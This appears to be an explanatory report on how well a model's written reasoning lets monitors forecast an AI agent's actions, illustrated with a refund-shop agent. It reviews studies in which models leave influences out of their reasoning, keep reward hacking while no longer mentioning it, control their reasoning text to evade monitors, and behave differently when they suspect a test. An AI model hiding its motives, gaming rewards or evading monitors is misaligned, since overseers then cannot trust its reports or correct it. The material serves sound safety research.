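A monitor that forecasts well on one task may fail on a different task, after the developer retrains the model, or when the agent detects signs that it is being tested. Monitors that rely on written reasoning are especially prone to failure, because the reasoning can omit the real cause of a decision or justify a choice the model could have made without it.

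### Causes the reasoning leaves out

Researchers often look for omissions by planting a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions its influence. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long outdated, in this way. Cues included an answer suggested by the user and example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models produced plausible arguments for wrong answers without mentioning the cues.

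Two years later, reasoning models still left most hints out of their written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another and, in a separate run, the reverse question. Some models answered yes both times and gave reasons for each answer. GPT-4o mini showed a consistent bias of this kind on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on 0.04%.

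The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible. Chen and colleagues measured how often the model mentioned an influence that had changed its answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often an unstated bias appeared at all. A forecaster needs both rates. Suppose a note about earlier refunds changes the shop's decision in 16% of requests, and the agent mentions the note in a quarter of those. Then in 12% of all requests, the note changes the decision but the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it.

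How often a cue changes a model's answer depends heavily on the cue. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b exam questions with two possible answers and added cues such as a professor's opinion or a fake answer key. One set of six cues changed 35% of the model's answers, and another set of six changed 16%.

#### Removing a news article

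Real prompts usually contain several pieces of evidence, none labelled as a hint. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) studies such prompts with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict world events. The model reads a question and a few news articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability.

The researchers took 354 questions and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They ran each version three times and averaged the stated probabilities. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed. Because two traces from the same prompt already differ by chance, they used

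reasoning change = similarity among traces with the article − similarity between traces with and without it.

If traces from the full prompt have an average similarity of 0.40 to one another and 0.34 to traces written without the article, the reasoning change is the difference, 0.06. A value of zero means removing the article changed the wording no more than rerunning the full prompt would.

Changes in the forecast were only weakly correlated with changes in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 0.05 in 460 comparisons. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than would be expected by chance.

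The 23% may be too high, because an average of three runs is noisy. If the stated probability typically varies by 0.1 between runs, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of

√(0.1²/3 + 0.1²/3) ≈ 0.08.

A move of 0.05 could then easily be chance, in which case there would be no influence to find in the reasoning. The similarity score counts shared words and character sequences, so it could also fail to detect that a trace omits one decisive sentence. Both problems would make the reasoning look less informative than it is.

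The same model was much more open about evidence that someone had added. Sarfati and colleagues inserted one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, into the prompts for 489 questions:

| | Reasoning mentioned the article | Reasoning didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The article swayed the forecast | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| The forecast resisted the article | 14.7% | 1.6% |

A question counted as mentioning the article if any of its three traces mentioned it. Of the individual traces in which the article had swayed the model, 3.8% didn't mention it.

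These rates aren't directly comparable with the 23%, because the two experiments counted different things. But an article that argues for a particular answer gives the model something obvious to cite, while one of several ordinary articles may shift the forecast without standing out. At the shop, the reasoning would probably mention a note saying that the customer had dropped the kettle, but it might not mention the small effect of each routine record.

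Sarfati and colleagues also used a probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be correct. Across all 1,792 comparisons from both experiments, changes in the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the forecast. The score moved in the same direction as the forecast in 83.6% of comparisons, and in 78.5% of the 107 where the reasoning hadn't changed. It moved less in these cases (0.065) than in matched cases where the forecast had shifted by the same amount (0.088).

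"Lie detector" is too strong a name for the probe, which can show that something has changed the model's confidence but not which article did it. An auditor would also need to run the model on both versions of the prompt to measure the change. The weaker correlation, 0.215 for the reasoning, came only from the removal experiment, so it doesn't cover the same cases as the stronger one.

### Reasoning the model does not need

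Written reasoning is a more reliable signal when the model can't reach its decision without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases this argument on the layered architecture of language models. A model produces each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can use activations from earlier tokens, but only from lower layers, so a chain of dependent steps can't be longer than the number of layers. To continue the chain, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer.

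If each layer performs one step, a network with 60 layers can perform at most 60 dependent steps before it writes its first token. Over 100 tokens, it can perform about 6,000. Long calculations and plans therefore have to pass through the text, but short ones can be done without appearing in it.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) calls these two cases computation and rationalisation. In computation, the text holds intermediate results that the model needs, while in rationalisation the model could have reached the decision without the text. Most hint experiments test rationalisation, since copying a professor's suggested answer takes no working out. The text can still sound convincing, like the reasons models wrote for steered tool choices.

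The kettle decision depends on only a few facts, so the agent may need little or no written reasoning to make it. If a customer instead returned 11 of 30 items bought with overlapping discounts, the agent would probably have to write out the sums, and a monitor could follow them to forecast the payment.

#### Testing whether the answer depends on the text

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this dependence by inserting an error into one step of the reasoning and removing everything after it. They then measured the model's margin, which is how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of the best alternative:

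loss = 100 × (original margin − margin after the error) / |original margin|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. If it rises from 4 to 6, the loss is −50%, which means the model became more confident in the correct answer after its reasoning was damaged.

On school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost more than 96% of their margin on average. Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of logic puzzles correctly, but its average loss of margin was −52.5%. A sound argument from Gemma might not have shown a monitor how the model reached its answer.

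Errors did the most damage when they came 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and later steps contributed little. The arithmetic traces were only about six steps long, so this result is weak evidence about traces with thousands of words. Because the researchers also removed the later steps, the damage reflects both the error and the shorter argument. All three models are also fairly old, and none is a dedicated reasoning model.

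Sarfati and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model in the same family. They made it answer before reasoning. On 67% of the main test questions, this immediate answer matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning. The figures were 56% and 64% on two sets of news questions unlike its training data. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 percentage points.

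The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test. For questions like these, forcing an answer at the start gives the earliest possible forecast. It took 50 to 70 times less computation than full reasoning, but it missed the usual final answer on about a third of the main questions. Those are the questions where waiting for the reasoning could help.

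#### How much models can solve without writing

The tasks that need written reasoning change as models improve. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.5 is right half the time on questions that would take people about three minutes, and that this time had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

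More recent tests by the British government's AI Security Institute found a much larger increase in mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, without writing out its steps GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most.

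At one doubling a year, going from six minutes to 40 would take about 2.7 years. The two groups used different tasks and different people for comparison, so Astra's result doesn't prove that the general trend has sped up. Still, an employee could decide the kettle request in a minute or two. If the comparison holds for customer service, current models can make such decisions without writing any reasoning.

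A model that could decide without reasoning may still be influenced by the reasoning it writes. In earlier experiments on when an assistant should speak, cutting off or replacing the reasoning changed some decisions. The shop can check whether this happens with its agent by comparing decisions on the same requests with and without reasoning. If the reasoning often changes the decision, the reasoning is worth monitoring even on easy cases.

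### How training changes the reasoning

Developers might try to prevent misbehaviour by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions misbehaving. The model can avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour or by no longer mentioning it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a coding model trained under strong pressure of this kind still cheated but no longer wrote about its intention to cheat.

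Google found a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The company's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes reward hacking, which means earning a high training score through a trick instead of doing the task properly. Training acted directly on the model's reasoning, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

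Over the same run, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its text. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46. In that case, a monitor that counted mentions would have shown a decrease in hacking when it had actually increased.

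In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The refund shop could make the same mistake by penalising every trace that mentions a customer's refund history. The agent might learn to stop mentioning the history but still deny refunds to the same customers.

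#### Changes without direct pressure

Reasoning can become less informative even if no one penalises it. OpenAI's November 2026 study examined how training affects two abilities that make models harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

The first ability improved as base models reached lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. It uses the surprise −ln q(y) introduced earlier:

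perplexity = exp(average surprise per token).

If a model gives the next two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the average surprise is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Lowering perplexity is a basic goal of training a language model, so developers can't avoid this effect just by leaving the reasoning alone later. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that the relationship between perplexity and monitorability is consistent and that all leading developers should publish it for their own models.

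OpenAI found that some changes to a network's design also help models work without writing out their steps. One possible change is a loop, which sends information through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Using the layers of a 60-layer network three times raises the limit on dependent steps from 60 to 180 without any extra text.

GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses such a loop. But according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says Astra became harder to monitor because it is more capable, not because of the loop or direct pressure on its reasoning. The article objects that OpenAI hasn't considered changes in the training text, which may now include many descriptions of how companies monitor reasoning.

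What developers can do depends on the cause. They could avoid a particular network design or filter the training text, but if the cause is general capability, the problem will return with every stronger model. OpenAI's own study suggests that both capability and design contribute in general, but it doesn't settle how much each contributed to Astra.

### Control over what the reasoning contains

A model that needs written reasoning might still be able to choose what to leave out of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured this ability, called controllability. Each test paired a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a relevant word, like "chromosome" in a genetics problem.

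Across 13 models, the share of traces that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models usually understood the instruction. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but kept doing so. They had much more control over their final text. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a summary of the same study, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning 2.7% of the time and instructions about its final output 61.9% of the time.

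Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. The researchers searched automatically for prompts that would increase control, but the best ones didn't work well for new kinds of instruction.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time. The test is indirect because avoiding a word at a user's request is different from hiding a motive, and a model might find one easier than the other. The study also covers only a few kinds of instruction.

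The low scores also didn't apply to every model. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, stronger than any model available in autumn 2026. Google released it before the test existed, and nobody knew about this control at the time.

OpenAI's Astra has much better control over its reasoning than its predecessor, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, and the British institute found the same trend in its tests of recent models. But even these models struggled to keep leaving out content they were told to omit when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网科技 reports. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the results don't show how often they omit things in ordinary use. Newer models have also become better at avoiding monitors in general, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

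Evidence on how reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, affects controllability is mixed. In the March study, it reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten in a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics. According to OpenAI's November study, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, so the effect probably depends on the model and what the training rewards.

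This kind of control is easier in refund decisions than in long research tasks, because the reasoning may be only a few hundred words. A model could also omit information unintentionally. For example, if the shop tells its agent never to mention a customer's refund count in replies, a model with good control over its text might also keep the count out of its reasoning.

### When the agent suspects a test

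Researchers use test runs to estimate how well a signal predicts an agent's decision, but the agent may behave differently if it recognises the runs as tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

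Suspicion alone doesn't make a forecast wrong. It does so when it changes the decision and is more common in the test than in normal use. Suppose the refund agent grants 20% of late requests when it suspects a test and 40% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 96% of simulated requests but only 10% of real ones. The share of refunds would then be

- simulated: 0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.40 ≈ 0.21,
- real: 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.38.

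A monitor calibrated on the simulated requests would forecast refunds far too rarely, even if it ranked the requests correctly. Resampling has the same weakness because its simulated customers and copied databases may look artificial to the agent.

Reasoning traces can help detect the problem. *Monitoring Monitorability* notes that they have shown whether a model knows it is being evaluated. The shop could compare the agent's decisions when it mentions a possible test with those when it doesn't. But a model may also suspect a test without writing about it, so comparing the forecasts with decisions on real requests is a better check.

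### Which signals each cause affects

Some of these causes weaken only the written reasoning, while others could also affect tool calls or probes:

| Cause | Written reasoning | Searches and tool calls | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmentioned influence | Misses it | May show what the agent read, but not how much it mattered | May detect the effect without identifying the cause |
| Reasoning not needed | May only justify the choice | Still needed to obtain missing facts | May give an earlier forecast |
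| Training | May become less informative | Change if the agent's behaviour changes | May stop working after an update |
| Control over the text | May leave things out | May also be open to control | Little evidence |
| Suspicion of a test | Changes with the behaviour | Change with the behaviour | May be miscalibrated in normal use |

Tool calls remain the most reliable signal when the agent doesn't need written reasoning. A model may be able to weigh the delivery date and the fault without writing, but it still has to look up the date, and that lookup will be visible to the monitor. This advantage disappears if the shop puts all the records into the prompt at the start.

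Tool calls may be a worse signal if an agent learns to control what monitors see. In the controllability study, models had far more control over their final outputs than over their reasoning. A tool call resembles an output because the model writes it for someone or something else to use. The study didn't test whether models can choose misleading lookups, so this is only a possibility.

Probes avoid some of the problems with text, which helps explain why they often forecast better than text monitors. They don't need the model to mention an influence, and the forecasting experiment found a signal in many cases where the reasoning had not changed. But a model may not act on information that a probe can read, as Sun and colleagues found with unnecessary tool calls. When Ye and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B a task that required tracking nested brackets, probes recovered the current nesting depth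 with 82% accuracy, but the model got every answer wrong.

Duan's tests of fine-tuned models showed that training can also weaken probes. If training shortens the reasoning, probes that combine many positions have fewer positions to use. An agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects every signal, because the decision itself may change.

### Why imperfect reasoning can still help

For most practical purposes, a record of an agent is useful if it lets a monitor identify the behaviour it is meant to detect. Critics of monitoring sometimes argue that reasoning is of little use unless it reports everything that caused a decision, but *Monitoring Monitorability* replies that no partial record of an agent does this, whether it consists of text, actions or activations.

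The published results support this reply. In Google's training run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks in its reasoning after the damage. In the forecasting experiment, the model's reasoning openly cited most of the misleading articles that swayed its forecasts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. That work used models such as GPT-5 Thinking, so the advantage may be smaller for newer models.

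The reply is strongest when the monitor only needs to forecast the next action, as with the stated decisions in the poker study. It is weaker for an auditor, who needs to know why the agent made its decision.

A missing warning is less informative than a warning. If the refund agent writes that it will break the policy, the shop has good reason to hold the payment. If it writes nothing suspicious, the shop learns little unless it knows how often the agent breaks the policy without writing about it first.

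### Training for more informative reasoning

Developers can also train models to make their reasoning more useful. Hase and Potts' method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, rewards reasoning that helps another model predict what the first model would do in a changed case:

1. The model answers a question that includes a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and answers the same question without the cue.
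2. A second model reads the first answer and its reasoning, then predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, until the second model predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

The method discourages the model from claiming that a cue influenced it when it didn't, but doesn't try to stop the model from following cues.

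To score monitors, Hase and Potts combined how often they correctly detect a cue's influence with how often they correctly rule it out:

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of other answers cleared).

Suppose a cue changes 35 of 100 answers, and a monitor's score is the geometric mean of the share of changed answers it flags and the share of unchanged answers it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags nothing is right about 65 answers but scores zero, because it misses every changed answer. A monitor that flags 60% of the changed answers and leaves 80% of the others unflagged scores √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.69.

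Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points. It worked better than asking the model to reason longer or telling it how the test worked. In a comparison with an earlier training method that also rewrites reasoning to mention cues, it raised the score by 27 points, while the earlier method raised it by 5.

Training helped much less with ordinary changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about something else. It improved predictions of the model's answers to these questions by only about 2 points. One reason may be that useful reasoning was harder to produce for them. The model typically repaired about 90% of the faulty traces involving cues, but only about half of those involving ordinary changes.

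The training also didn't carry over to cues that argue against an answer. At the shop, an agent trained to mention a manager's advice to grant a refund might still leave out a manager's warning against granting one. Larger models weren't more faithful before training, but they improved more with training.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor. It rewards reasoning that contains information about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the decision:

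I = H(decision) − H(decision | reasoning),

where H, the entropy, measures uncertainty in bits. For a decision between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the refund agent denies refunds in 62% of runs, the uncertainty about its decision is 0.96 bits before reading the reasoning trace. Suppose the probability of a denial is 0.9 for 65% of traces and 0.1 for the other 35%. The overall denial rate is still 62%, but the average uncertainty after reading the trace falls to 0.47 bits. The trace therefore provides about 0.49 bits of information about the decision.

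This method improved monitoring in all three of the tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to shorten its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. The method also helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses in models without such damage.

This method doesn't train against a particular monitor, so it avoids some of the pressure that led other models to hide their intentions. But it doesn't require the reasoning to be faithful. If the refund agent wrote "I will decline" before every denial and "I will grant this" before every refund, the mutual information would be as high as possible, even if the agent never mentioned the four earlier refunds. Hase and Potts' method could penalise that omission by removing the refund history and testing whether the reasoning helps predict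 the new decision.
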